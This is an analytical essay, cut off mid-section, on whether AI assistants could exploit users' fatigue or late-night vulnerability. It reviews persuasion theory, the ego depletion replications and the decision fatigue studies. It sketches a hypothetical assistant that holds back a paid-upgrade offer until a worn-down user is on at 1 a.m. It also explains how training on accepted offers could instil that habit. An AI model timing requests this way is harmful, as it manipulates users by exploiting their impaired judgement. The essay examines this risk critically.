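# Could AI assistants exploit users' fatigue, mood and time-of-day vulnerability?

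## What it would mean to exploit a user's tired or low moment

People may resist influence less well when they are tired, in low spirits or up late. An AI assistant that talks with someone every day will encounter them in all of these states, so it could in principle save its requests for when they are least likely to refuse. Suppose an assistant sells a paid upgrade for the company that runs it. A user asks a quick question at 10 a.m., then returns in the evening and spends hours on a job application that keeps going wrong. The assistant could offer the upgrade in the morning, but it waits until 1 a.m. to make the offer, in the same words and at the same price.

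The 1 a.m. offer is a timed request, meaning a request, offer or argument made at a moment chosen because the user's state makes agreement more likely. That state is a temporary vulnerability, a passing condition in which a person is less able than usual to resist influence.

Timing a request to a user's tired or low moment does the user real harm only if four conditions hold. Tiredness or discouragement must change how far a given message shifts what the user thinks or does. The assistant must be able to detect the state in conversation or guess it from the clock. Something must make the assistant act on what it detects. And the gain over asking at an ordinary hour must be large enough to matter. The clock is the easiest signal to get but a crude one, since 1 a.m. is the middle of a night nurse's shift and a good hour for some people who are naturally at their best late.

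Detecting tiredness is harmless in itself. A different assistant, talking to the same user at the same hour, might mention that the upgrade will still be available tomorrow and suggest sleeping on it. It relies on the same judgment of the user's state, and it openly explains its suggestion.

### The moment, the wording and the person

Timing a request to a user's low moment is different from tailoring its wording to their mood. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) describes systems that gauge a user's mood from text and adjust the message, using sympathetic language for frustrated users and assertive or urgent prompts for hesitant ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of interfaces that defend users against manipulation, notes that language models can do this tailoring live, whereas older tricks like the countdown timer were static. The upgrade offer involves no tailoring.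 An experiment on timing therefore has to hold the message constant and vary only the hour or the user's state, so that effects of wording aren't mistaken for effects of timing.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that emotionally manipulative messages sent just as a user said goodbye raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The timing matters, but it is tied to an event in the conversation, and the effect does not depend on the user being tired or sad.

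A passing state also differs from a lasting trait. *The Human Vulnerabilities & Exploits (HVE) Framework* (2026), a catalogue of the weaknesses that fraudsters use, covers both. It lists personality, age and mild cognitive impairment among the lasting risk factors. For passing states, it cites George Loewenstein's "hot–cold empathy gap", in which calm people underestimate how strongly emotions and drives will sway them once aroused. If that gap extends to late-night discouragement, a user who sets preferences at 10 a.m. will be a poor judge of the protection they will need at 1 a.m. *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (2026), a study of financial scams, goes further and treats susceptibility itself as a state that changes with circumstances, timing and the scammer's tactics. A seller could use traits to decide whom to approach and states to decide when. Evidence that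 some people are easier to persuade than others does not show whether the same person is easier to persuade at night.

### What could make an assistant pick the moment

The simplest source of such exploitation is the operator's design. A company can write a rule that shows offers after 11 p.m., or test several hours and keep the one that sells most. An assistant that can start conversations would give the company more moments to choose from.

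Training could produce the same behaviour even if nobody asked for it. If developers reward a model when users accept offers, training strengthens whatever the model tended to do before they accepted. If tired users accept more often and the conversation shows signs of their tiredness, the model could learn to make offers when those signs appear.

The remaining source is the model's own reasoning in context. A model given a sales target and a timestamp might infer, within a single conversation, that the user is worn down and that now is a good time to push a sale.

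These sources leave different traces. A rule can be found in the code or the instructions. A trained habit may show only in statistics over thousands of conversations, while reasoning in context may appear in the text a model writes before it answers, if it writes any. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) made a related distinction in a set of Google DeepMind experiments. In one condition, they instructed the model to use specific manipulative tactics towards a hidden goal. In another, they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. Manipulation in the second condition reveals more about the model's own tendencies, because in the first it is largely the work of whoever wrote the instructions.

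### Persuasion, compliance and manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues count any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour as persuasion. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound reasons, which the person can weigh and reject. Manipulation bypasses or impairs the person's reasoning. On their account, the process of manipulation wrongs the person by subverting their judgement, even when the attempt fails, and the outcome may also leave them worse off. An offer made at 1 a.m. could therefore wrong a user who turns it down.

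Compliance is a narrower concept, which Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, define as acquiescence to a request that the target recognises as a request. It doesn't require a change of mind. They describe an experiment in Poland in which researchers put a card resembling a parking ticket under the windscreen wipers of illegally parked cars. Drivers who were frightened and then found that the card was only an advertisement were more likely to agree to a request than drivers who got a fake ticket and stayed anxious, or drivers who had no fright at all. The scare had not given them any reason to agree. Compliance is enough for an assistant that sells upgrades, because a subscription bought at 1 a.m. keeps charging the user even if they regret it in the morning.

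Whether a timed request is manipulation depends on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. A single polite offer applies no pressure and may contain nothing false. But the user cannot see why it came at that hour, and Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition fits even better, since it includes "playing on a supposed weakness" of the target. Michael Cholbi has linked manipulation to ego depletion, the much-disputed hypothesis that exerting self-control weakens later self-control. On his account, a person whose resistance to temptation has worn down may form intentions that do not reflect their considered values.

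Most of these accounts assume that the manipulator has a purpose, which a habit picked up in training may lack. On Michael Klenk's less demanding account, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, influencing people is manipulative if the influencer disregards whether the method shows them reasons to do what the influencer wants. A developer who rewards a model for accepted offers and never checks how it wins them comes close to that description.

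*Draining the Will to Make the Sale* (2017) argues that marketing which exploits ego depletion is impermissible for the same reason as spiking someone's drink to impair their judgement. The comparison fits best where the seller causes the impairment, for instance by dragging out a session until the user gets tired. An assistant that waits for the user to tire is more like a salesman who waits for a customer to get drunk. That is perhaps less bad, but it still relies on the customer's impaired judgement.

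The fact that some users will be tired whenever an offer comes does not excuse deliberately timing an offer for when a user is tired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about nudges, which are also defended as unavoidable. Passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not entitle anyone to push a rival for a job out of the door on purpose.

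### Why tiredness should help weak arguments

Much of the research on persuadability is based on the elaboration likelihood model. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, developed it to make sense of conflicting findings. Nearly every variable that psychologists had studied, even one as simple as the speaker's expertise, increased persuasion in some experiments, decreased it in others and made no difference in the rest.

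Their explanation depends on elaboration, which is how carefully a person thinks about the information in a message that bears on the issue. Elaboration ranges from no thought at all to close scrutiny of every argument, depending on the person's motivation and ability. When it is high, attitudes change by what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, in which people judge the arguments on their merits. People who elaborate little take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as a likeable or expert source, the number of arguments or a pleasant feeling. Petty and Cacioppo compare a student who has studied for an exam and works through each question with one who hasn't studied and falls back on rules such as that "a" is seldom the right answer. Mental fatigue, the tiredness and unwillingness to make an effort that follow long mental work, should reduce elaboration by lowering both motivation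 and ability.

It does not follow that tired people agree more. Scrutiny exposes a bad argument and brings out the force of a good one, so losing it can help or hurt the persuader. A toy formula, much simpler than the model itself, makes this plain. Let *e* be the share of a person's judgement that rests on the arguments, *q* the quality of those arguments and *c* the pull of the cues:

change in attitude = *e* × *q* + (1 − *e*) × *c*

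Take a likeable source with *c* = 1, and let *e* fall from 0.8 in a rested person to 0.2 in a tired one.

| | Rested (*e* = 0.8) | Tired (*e* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments (*q* = 3) | +2.6 | +1.4 |
| Weak arguments (*q* = −2) | −1.4 | +0.4 |

When the user is tired, the weak message succeeds mildly instead of failing, and the strong one loses nearly half its effect. In general, tiredness helps the persuader whenever the messenger is more appealing than the case (*c* > *q*). An upgrade that would suit the user should therefore sell better at 10 a.m., while a poor fit should sell better at 1 a.m. if the user likes the assistant. If the user finds the assistant irritating, *c* is negative and the late hour can make even a decent offer fail.

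Petty and Cacioppo argue that some influences, possibly including mood, bias people's thoughts in a favourable or unfavourable direction without making them think less. They also argue that attitudes formed by the peripheral route fade sooner, are easier to change with counterarguments and predict behaviour less well than attitudes formed by careful thought.

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, tested a closely related theory on 207 students. They read an interview in which a university administrator praised or insulted undergraduates and then gave two or six arguments for a proposal, such as sleeping much less than eight hours a night. Students who expected to discuss that topic later changed their opinions more when they read six arguments, whether or not the administrator was likeable. Those who expected to discuss something else changed their opinions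 more when he was likeable, however many arguments he gave. But Chaiken varied how much the students cared about the topic, and all of them were presumably equally rested, so applying the result to tired people is an inference.

Some psychologists reject the division into two routes. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argued for a single route, but credited the two-route models with showing why a variable like expertise has different effects in different circumstances.

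### The statistics behind the evidence

Effect size, written *d*, is the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 52% of the treated group score above the control group's average at *d* = 0.06, and about 67% do at *d* = 0.45, compared with 50% if there is no effect. Suppose that 10% of rested users would buy the upgrade, and that users buy once their willingness passes some threshold. A tiredness effect of 0.06 would raise the share who buy to about 11%, and an effect of 0.45 would raise it to about 20%. The smaller effect would be too small to notice in any one person, but it would add roughly 11,000 sales over a million offers.

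Small effects also require large samples to detect. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), an experiment needs about 80 people in each group to detect a *d* of 0.45 and about 4,400 to detect 0.06. Small studies that report large effects are therefore often misleading, because journals tend to publish the ones that found a large effect by chance. In a preregistered study, the researchers publicly fix their hypotheses and analysis before they see the data, which stops them from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked.

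A Bayes factor measures how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. For someone who thought an effect and no effect equally likely, a factor of 4 in favour of "no effect" raises the probability of no effect from 50% to 80%. A Bayes factor can therefore support the absence of an effect, which a non-significant result cannot do by itself. Its value depends on how large an effect the rival hypothesis predicts, so two analysts can get different Bayes factors from the same data.

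The elaboration likelihood model has been tested in multi-laboratory replications, in which many teams run the same experiment and pool their results. A classic 1983 experiment found that the quality of arguments matters more to people who enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Many Labs 3 repeated it with 2,365 participants. According to *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, but the difference between the two kinds of people did not reliably appear. Petty and Cacioppo pointed to possible flaws in the procedure, and Petty and two colleagues obtained the effect with a revised one. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then ran the revised version at nine sites with 1,219 people. The effect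 appeared but was much smaller, accounting for roughly 2% of the variation in people's responses. They could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the old one. These results support a weak form of the model's central prediction for a lasting trait, but they leave open how much a few tired hours would change.

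## Ego depletion in the laboratory and in large replications

Ego depletion, the idea that self-control weakens with use, is the best-known reason to expect people to give in more easily after a long day. If the idea is right, a user who has spent the evening forcing themselves through a job application has less self-control left when the assistant makes its offer. The idea spread well beyond psychology. Friese, Loschelder and colleagues (2019), in *Is Ego Depletion Real?*, mention that even Barack Obama said he had changed his behaviour to avoid depletion. By 2019, ego depletion was also one of the most disputed findings in the field.

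### The radish experiment

For *Ego Depletion* (1998), Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues recruited 67 psychology students for what they described as a study of taste. They asked the students to skip a meal beforehand and baked chocolate chip cookies in the laboratory so that the room smelled of them. A pile of cookies and chocolates sat on the table next to a bowl of radishes. The experimenter told some students to eat at least two or three radishes and no chocolate, and others to eat only the chocolate, then left for about five minutes and watched through a one-way mirror. A few radish eaters picked up cookies to sniff them, but none took a bite. A third group skipped the food.

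Everyone then worked on puzzles that involved tracing a geometric figure without lifting the pencil or going over any line twice. The students didn't know that the puzzles were impossible, and they could ring a bell to give up. The radish eaters gave up after 8.35 minutes on average, compared with 18.90 minutes for the chocolate eaters and 20.86 minutes for the students who had eaten nothing. The difference between the radish and chocolate groups is a *d* of about 1.8, which is very large for psychology. Baumeister and colleagues reported in a footnote that a junior high school student in Rhode Island repeated the experiment for a science fair and got almost the same result.

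Most later studies follow this two-task design. One group does a task that requires self-control, a comparison group does an easy version or nothing, and both then do a second, seemingly unrelated task. If participants are randomly assigned to the groups, any reliable gap on the second task must come from the first. Baumeister and colleagues used unrelated tasks to test whether self-control works like a skill, a mental program that needs switching on, or a supply that runs down with use. If it were a skill, using it for five minutes should not affect performance on the puzzles, and if it were a program, resisting the cookies should improve performance. Only the supply account predicted what they found.

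In one of their other experiments, 39 students tried the same impossible puzzles after agreeing to record a speech about a rise in tuition fees. Students who had chosen which side to argue gave up after about 14 minutes, even if they had chosen the side they already believed in. Students assigned a side by the experimenter lasted 23 minutes. In another experiment, students who had stifled their feelings during a funny or sad film solved fewer anagrams afterwards. In the last, a demanding first task made people more likely to take whichever option required no action.

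That last result complicates the prediction for an assistant that sells upgrades. A user who becomes less likely to act at 1 a.m. would ignore an offer that needs a click, but would also fail to cancel a free trial that turns into a paid subscription overnight.

### Fuel, conservation and motivation

Baumeister and colleagues proposed, based on these results, that all acts of will use one limited resource, which recovers with rest. This theory was later called the strength model. Its early version treated the resource as a kind of fuel that a depleted person had run low on. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, a recent essay defending the theory, Baumeister explains that he gave up this view because depleted people could still perform well when researchers offered them a good incentive, which would be impossible if the fuel had run out. They were even more depleted afterwards. He concluded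 that people reduce their effort to conserve what remains, much as a tired runner slows down long before their muscles fail. Researchers also thought for a while that the resource might be glucose, but *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* (2025) notes that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have cast doubt on this.

The revision made the theory more plausible and harder to refute. If depleted people can draw on a reserve when they care enough, anyone who does well on the second task may have been depleted but cared enough to use the reserve.

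Some psychologists explain the same results without a limited resource. Inzlicht and Schmeichel (2012), in *What is ego depletion?*, attributed them to motivation and attention. On their account, exerting self-control is unpleasant, and the unpleasantness builds up. After a while people want to stop working and enjoy themselves, so they put less effort into the next demanding task and respond more to anything gratifying. Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed a related account based on opportunity cost. A person can concentrate on only a few things at once, so concentrating on one task means giving up others. On this view, the feeling of effort is a running estimate of the value of what the person is giving up. It grows as the task continues with little reward and the alternatives look better, and it should shrink if the task becomes more rewarding.

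The conservation, motivation and opportunity-cost accounts differ less in what they predict for a tired user at 1 a.m. than their supporters' disputes suggest. All three imply that a high enough price should prompt the user to think carefully but a small monthly charge would not, so cheap offers are the most likely to be accepted without much thought. The original fuel theory, by contrast, implied that a worn-out user might be unable to resist even a ruinous purchase.

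### Three large replications

By 2010 the published evidence for ego depletion looked overwhelming, and a meta-analysis that year put the average effect at *d* = 0.62. But journals had published mainly the experiments that worked. Replication Index's *Is Ego-Depletion Resistant to Replication Failures?* (2022) argues that this practice has left whole topics in psychology resting on illusory evidence. Later meta-analyses that tried to correct for the missing failures concluded that the effect was negligible. Such corrections depend on assumptions about unpublished studies, so the better test was to run large new experiments and publish the results whatever they showed.

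Three groups did so: Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*; Dang, Barker and colleagues (2021) in *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*; and Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*. The ranges in the last column are 95% confidence intervals, which give the effects reasonably compatible with each result.

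| Study | First task, hard version | Second task | Laboratories | People | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues, 2016 | Press a key for words with an "e", unless a vowel is near it | Find the odd digit out of three | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 (−0.07 to 0.15) |
| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | Name the colour of the letters in clashing colour words | Identify a letter while ignoring a flash on the other side of the screen | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) |
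| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | Cross out "e"s under an awkward rule, or write a story without the letters A and N | Trace impossible figures, or guess unusual quantities | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) |

Hagger and colleagues repeated a computerised experiment from 2014 that had found an effect size of 0.69. Discover magazine reported that 22 of the 23 laboratories had predicted at least a small effect before they began, so the result is hard to attribute to teams who wanted the theory to fail.

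Dang and colleagues picked a pair of tasks that had produced an effect of 0.48 in a single preregistered experiment, and recruited laboratories with experience of depletion research. They found a small effect on both errors and speed. A further analysis left out 340 people whose answers were no better than guessing. This raised the effect on speed to 0.16, the figure often quoted, but the effect on errors, which was the main outcome, stayed at 0.10. The researchers had not planned this exclusion, so 0.10 is the safer number.

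Vohs and colleagues gave each laboratory a choice of two procedures. In 20 laboratories, participants spent seven minutes crossing out every "e" on a page, which built up a habit. They then spent up to eight minutes on a second page, where half of them had to check the neighbouring letters for vowels before deciding whether to cross out each "e". Everyone then attempted essentially the same puzzle as in 1998, including the bell. Those who had done the harder crossing-out gave up after 985 seconds rather than 1,012, a gap of about 27 seconds, compared with more than ten minutes in 1998. The other 16 laboratories used the story with forbidden letters, followed by questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has, and found practically no effect (*d* = 0.01).

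The Bayes factor in this study was 4.4 in favour of no effect. The rival hypothesis, which the team fixed in advance, was an effect of around 0.30, roughly halfway between the 0.62 of the 2010 meta-analysis and the 0.04 of the 2016 replication. The result is therefore evidence against a moderate effect, but much weaker evidence against a tiny one. Assuming that some effect existed, the researchers' best estimate of its size was 0.08.

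The average effect across the three replications, weighted by precision, is about 0.07, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.12. The tasks differ too much for the exact figure to be reliable, but it suggests that a few minutes of self-control do affect performance on the next task, and that the effect is about a ninth of the size reported in the literature in 2010.

### The participants who felt tired

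Vohs and colleagues found that the hard first task hurt later performance more among participants who said it had fatigued them, a result that bears directly on tired users. Earlier studies had found the same pattern, and the team had predicted it. However, they labelled the finding exploratory because they hadn't specified in advance how they would test it.

The label matters because they tested seven characteristics that might have made depletion worse, including frustration, motivation and beliefs about willpower, and only fatigue was significant. If none of the seven made any difference and the tests were independent, chance would produce at least one significant result about 30% of the time.

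Another problem is that participants rated how tired the first task had made them only after finishing the second. Someone who had just given up on a puzzle might well remember the first task as exhausting. Participants were assigned the first task at random, but those who found eight minutes of crossing out letters tiring may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as having slept badly or not wanting to be there. The result is a good reason to run an experiment that makes people properly tired, but it is weak evidence about what that experiment would find.

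The same study tested the motivational account, which predicts that people care less about a second task after a hard first one. Participants reported caring just as much. The researchers took this as support for the original theory, but the study found so little depletion that a loss of motivation had little chance to show up.

### The defenders' replies

Baumeister regards ego depletion as one of the best-replicated findings in social psychology. His central argument is that the failed replications never depleted anyone, so they didn't test what depletion does. He writes that ego depletion is a kind of fatigue, and that waking up ten minutes early does less harm than losing four hours of sleep. Laboratories usually pay participants by the half hour, and that time has to cover late arrivals, instructions and both tasks, so the tiring part gets cut short.

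This objection has some force against the 2016 replication. Baumeister and Vohs complained at the time that its tasks were new and largely untested. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, take no side on whether the effect exists, but they explain the problem with the letter task. Self-control means overriding an impulse or a habit, and participants who had never done the task had no habit of pressing the key at every "e". Hagger and Chatzisarantis said that they had followed Baumeister's recommendation in choosing the task, but Baumeister says that they rejected every procedure he suggested and that he then passed on a computerised one from a colleague without knowing anything about it.

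He also cites a reanalysis by Junhua Dang, the lead researcher on the second replication, which found the predicted effect to the limited extent that the 2016 tasks had depleted people. But such an analysis has to separate the participants the task affected from those it didn't, so it loses much of the protection of random assignment, as the fatigue result does.

The 2021 study by Vohs and colleagues is much harder to dismiss. Kathleen Vohs, who had written with Baumeister on depletion for years and joined him in criticising the 2016 tasks, designed it with Brandon Schmeichel, another depletion researcher. Specialists in depletion listed possible tasks, and the participating laboratories rated how well each would work before data collection began. Mark Muraven, a co-author of the 1998 paper, ran one of the laboratories, and the team thanked Baumeister for his help. Live experimenters ran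 the sessions, which addresses Baumeister's complaint that replications rely too much on computers. The first page of crossing-out established the habit that was missing in 2016. Participants also found the hard version much more effortful than the easy one, with ratings that differed by more than one and a half standard deviations.

Englert and Bertrams still criticized the tasks, mainly the test with the watermelon seeds. That test was meant to help identify conditions such as dementia, and participants scored points for guessing close to what a small earlier sample had guessed, regardless of the true number. It is doubtful that this measures self-control at all. The specialists' endorsement does not make the test valid, so it is fair to set that half of the study aside. Across the 20 laboratories that used the tracing puzzles, the effect is 0.12, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.24. This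 estimate is more favorable to the theory, but it is still a fifteenth of the 1998 result.

They also suggest that crossing out every "e" for 15 minutes is so boring that continuing takes self-control, which would have depleted both groups and narrowed the gap between them. That may be true, but the letter task was already common in the published studies, and boredom should have hidden the effect there too.

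Baumeister also argues that the 2021 results were mixed, and that the journal's editor had the team feature the failure and bury the success in an online supplement. By success he means an analysis of all 3,531 participants, which found a significant effect of 0.08. The main analysis excluded 30% of them, far more than the team had expected, under rules it had fixed in advance. The details are in the supplement, but the paper's abstract reports the 0.08, along with a Bayesian analysis of the full sample that favoured neither an effect nor its absence. The difference between 0.06 and 0.08 matters little for judging whether tired users are easy to exploit.

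He also argues that if these results were luck, about as many studies would find that people do better after exerting self-control as find that they do worse, whereas hundreds have found that they do worse and almost none that they do better. This would be right if researchers published their lucky results in both directions, but a student whose participants did better after the hard task would be more likely to conclude that the experiment had gone wrong than to publish the result.

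Only the defence's point about duration holds up, because the hard tasks took effort but did not make people very tired. In the 2021 study by Vohs and colleagues, participants' average fatigue on a seven-point scale was 3.29 after the hard task and 2.89 after the easy one, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Dang and colleagues found a similar difference in their study.

### Longer tasks and longer days

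In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) lengthened the first task. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding attention test, in which they had to resist looking towards a distraction. They then did a task in which they had to press a key for some signals and hold back for others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, in laboratories and online, the effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35 and hardly varied from place to place. The Bayes factor in favour of an effect was above 700. This is far stronger evidence than any before it, and it fits the defenders' claim that the earlier tasks were too mild.

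Baumeister takes the new result as a vindication. Michael Inzlicht, who co-wrote the motivational account, accepts the result but disagrees. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he points out that the original theory concerned brief acts of self-control, such as turning down a cookie, and that its supporters had insisted depletion was different from ordinary tiredness. He argues that if the effect takes half an hour of hard mental work to produce, it is mental fatigue, which psychologists have studied for over a century. He adds that the new study does not validate the thousand or so older ones that relied on brief tasks, including those on impulse buying. Inzlicht discloses that he has worked with Dang, though his argument does not depend on trusting either of them. The two camps now agree that long effort impairs later self-control and brief effort barely does, but they disagree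 about whether this supports the original theory.

Making tasks longer may not be enough to produce ego depletion. *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* (2025) combined one attention task with an easier or harder version of another. It predicted that the harder combination would become more depleting as the session went on, but found no evidence of this. Small studies will not settle the question either. Inzlicht estimates that an experiment with the longer task needs about 320 people to detect the effect reliably, but *Oculomotor response inhibition and distractor suppression following prior self-control exertion in athletes* (2026) had only about 60.

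The replications rule out the idea that an assistant could make users much less able to refuse a request by first giving them a fiddly five-minute form to fill in.

The large replications are weak evidence about people at the end of a working day, because their participants were hardly tired. If the whole effect came from tiredness and grew in proportion to it, the two 2021 studies would imply an effect of roughly 0.25 to 0.4 for each standard deviation of added fatigue, close to what the longer task produced. Those are large assumptions, and the 2021 data from Vohs and colleagues are also compatible with no effect. A day at work could have a larger effect than 40 minutes at a screen, or a smaller one, since people take breaks, eat lunch and put little effort into dull tasks. A user at 1 a.m. is also short of sleep, which none of these experiments varied. The better evidence on whole days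 comes from records of doctors and other professionals late in their shifts, which Baumeister and Inzlicht both cite.

The tasks also differ from the behaviour of interest. An effect of 0.33 would raise the share of users who buy the upgrade from 10% to about 17%, but only if failing to hold back a key press is a good model for failing to turn down an offer. A user who is tempted by the upgrade and trying to save money needs self-control to refuse it, whereas one who never wanted it can refuse without self-control, even when very tired.

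## Decision fatigue in records of real decisions

Decision fatigue is the hypothesis that people who have made many decisions become more likely to choose easier or default options. It grew out of ego depletion, but researchers have tested it mostly on records of people at work, who may make dozens of decisions a day. If the hypothesis is right, a user who has spent the evening choosing between versions of a cover letter will tend to take whichever option the assistant makes easiest.

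### The parole judges

The most famous evidence comes from Israeli parole boards. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days. Most of the prisoners wanted parole, and the rest wanted a change in their terms, such as the removal of a tracking device. A judge heard about 23 cases a day, at roughly six minutes each, and took two meal breaks, which split the day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the meal break.

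Danziger and colleagues suggested that the judges became mentally depleted and fell back on the default, which was to leave the prisoner's situation as it was. Refusing does seem to have been less work, since favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, and their written verdicts were nearly twice as long as those for unfavourable rulings. But nobody measured how tired the judges were, and a meal break provides rest, food and perhaps a better mood together. The researchers admitted this, but the story spread without the caveats. Daniel Kahneman, who had edited the paper for the journal, retold it in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, and the academic database Scopus lists more than 1,000 citations of the paper.

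The pattern is evidence of fatigue only if the strong cases were not concentrated early in each session. Danziger and colleagues argued that nobody could have arranged the cases that way. Judges chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. The order of cases depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they could not see how many cases had already been heard.

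Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and were told that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. In Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's data, those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they took lawyers into account. Glöckner (2016) pointed out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report how much of it remained. Lawyers cannot be the whole explanation, because even if every early prisoner had a lawyer and no late one did, the success rate by these figures would fall only from 35% to 15%, far less than it did in the parole study.

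Glöckner was suspicious of the size of the effect. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a *d* of 1.96, which is larger than the effect in the radish experiment. He showed with a simulation that much of the fall could occur even if the judge never tired. His simulated judge decides every case on its merits and grants 36% of requests, the real average. The cases come in random order, and she has about an hour per session. If the next case looks too long for the time left, she takes her break and hears that case first when she returns. Favourable rulings take longer, so with five minutes left she can fit in only 12% of the cases she would grant, compared with 46% of those she would refuse. She would therefore grant only about 13% of the cases that still fit. The long cases she has put off then raise the rate after the break.

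This explanation has two gaps. The simulated rate of favourable rulings started at about 45% rather than 65%. It requires the judge to guess how long a case will take, perhaps from the amount of paperwork, although the real judges supposedly knew nothing about the case in advance. Glöckner also simulated a judge who cannot guess. The rate still fell by about 15 percentage points when he left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original paper did, because those were more often long, favourable ones. He estimated that such artefacts could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points.

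In *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019) accepted that the order was random and tested the proposed explanation. If granting parole is the more tiring decision, a judge who has just granted several requests should be less likely to grant the next one than a judge who has refused them all. The original data showed the opposite. The results were more mixed when they allowed each judge to tire in a different way, but overall they found little support for depletion. They did not rule out that some looser kind of fatigue was responsible.

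Two of the original researchers returned to the same parole system in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), which used new data on 804 rulings mainly to find out whether early release affects reoffending. The share of prisoners who got parole fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session, an effect size (*d*) of roughly 0.7, about a third of the original. The researchers suggest that the effect may be smaller because they kept the last cases of each session in their analysis. Neither the prisoners' lawyers nor 11 other recorded characteristics accounted for the decline. The researchers also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that planning around breaks was the main cause.

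Meier and colleagues write that, according to officials, the prison service set the order of cases at random, whereas according to the 2011 paper it depended on when the lawyers arrived. The position of a case probably did affect the ruling, but by much less than the famous figure suggests. Meier and colleagues say that hunger, mood or general tiredness could be the reason.

### Doctors and their patients

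Much of the newer research comes from medicine, and its results are mixed. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, searched eight databases and found 82 relevant publications, 72 of them quantitative studies. Of the tests in those studies, 45% found a significant effect. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so it doesn't explain all of these results, but the cause need not be fatigue. They concluded that researchers had defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it inadequately. The percentage of significant results also doesn't measure the size of the effects.

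In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) studied records of 262,456 appointments with Australian GPs. They predicted that as the day went on, doctors would prescribe more of the drugs that are easy to hand out (antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepines) and fewer preventive drugs, such as statins, which patients may need persuading to take. For every 15 further patients, the odds of an antibiotic prescription rose by about 9%, and the odds of a statin prescription fell by about a fifth. Opioid prescriptions did not clearly change, and benzodiazepine prescriptions fell instead of rising.

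Antibiotic prescribing rose from about 12% of appointments to about 13%. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but not for the reason for the visit. If people with sudden infections tend to get the last appointments of the day, while people who need a routine check book the early ones, the same trends would appear even if doctors did not tire.

Comparing clock hours directly makes this problem worse. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined two million visits to Israeli military clinics. Doctors gave sick leave at 12.4% of visits around 8 a.m. and 8.0% around 4 p.m., while emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. Gutman and colleagues attributed both trends to decision fatigue. They adjusted for each doctor's habits but not for differences between patients, and soldiers who wake up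 ill presumably go to the clinic in the morning.

Their interpretation could also have explained the opposite result. They treat refusing sick leave as the easy choice for a tired army doctor, but if sick leave had become more common in the afternoon, they could have said that tired doctors find it easier to give soldiers what they want. Antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections, which earlier research had linked to decision fatigue, showed no consistent trend.

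*Decision fatigue in hospital medicine* (Kruer, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fatigue builds up over days. It followed 43 doctors at two American hospitals, who typically worked seven days in a row, and counted possible lapses, such as prescribing a laxative to a patient who was already taking a drug for diarrhoea. Lapses were no more common late in a run of working days. But each additional patient raised the odds of at least one lapse that day by about 11%. Most of that increase could arise simply because each extra patient is another chance for a lapse. Going from 13 patients to 14 would raise the odds by about 9% for that reason alone.

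### The Swedish nurses

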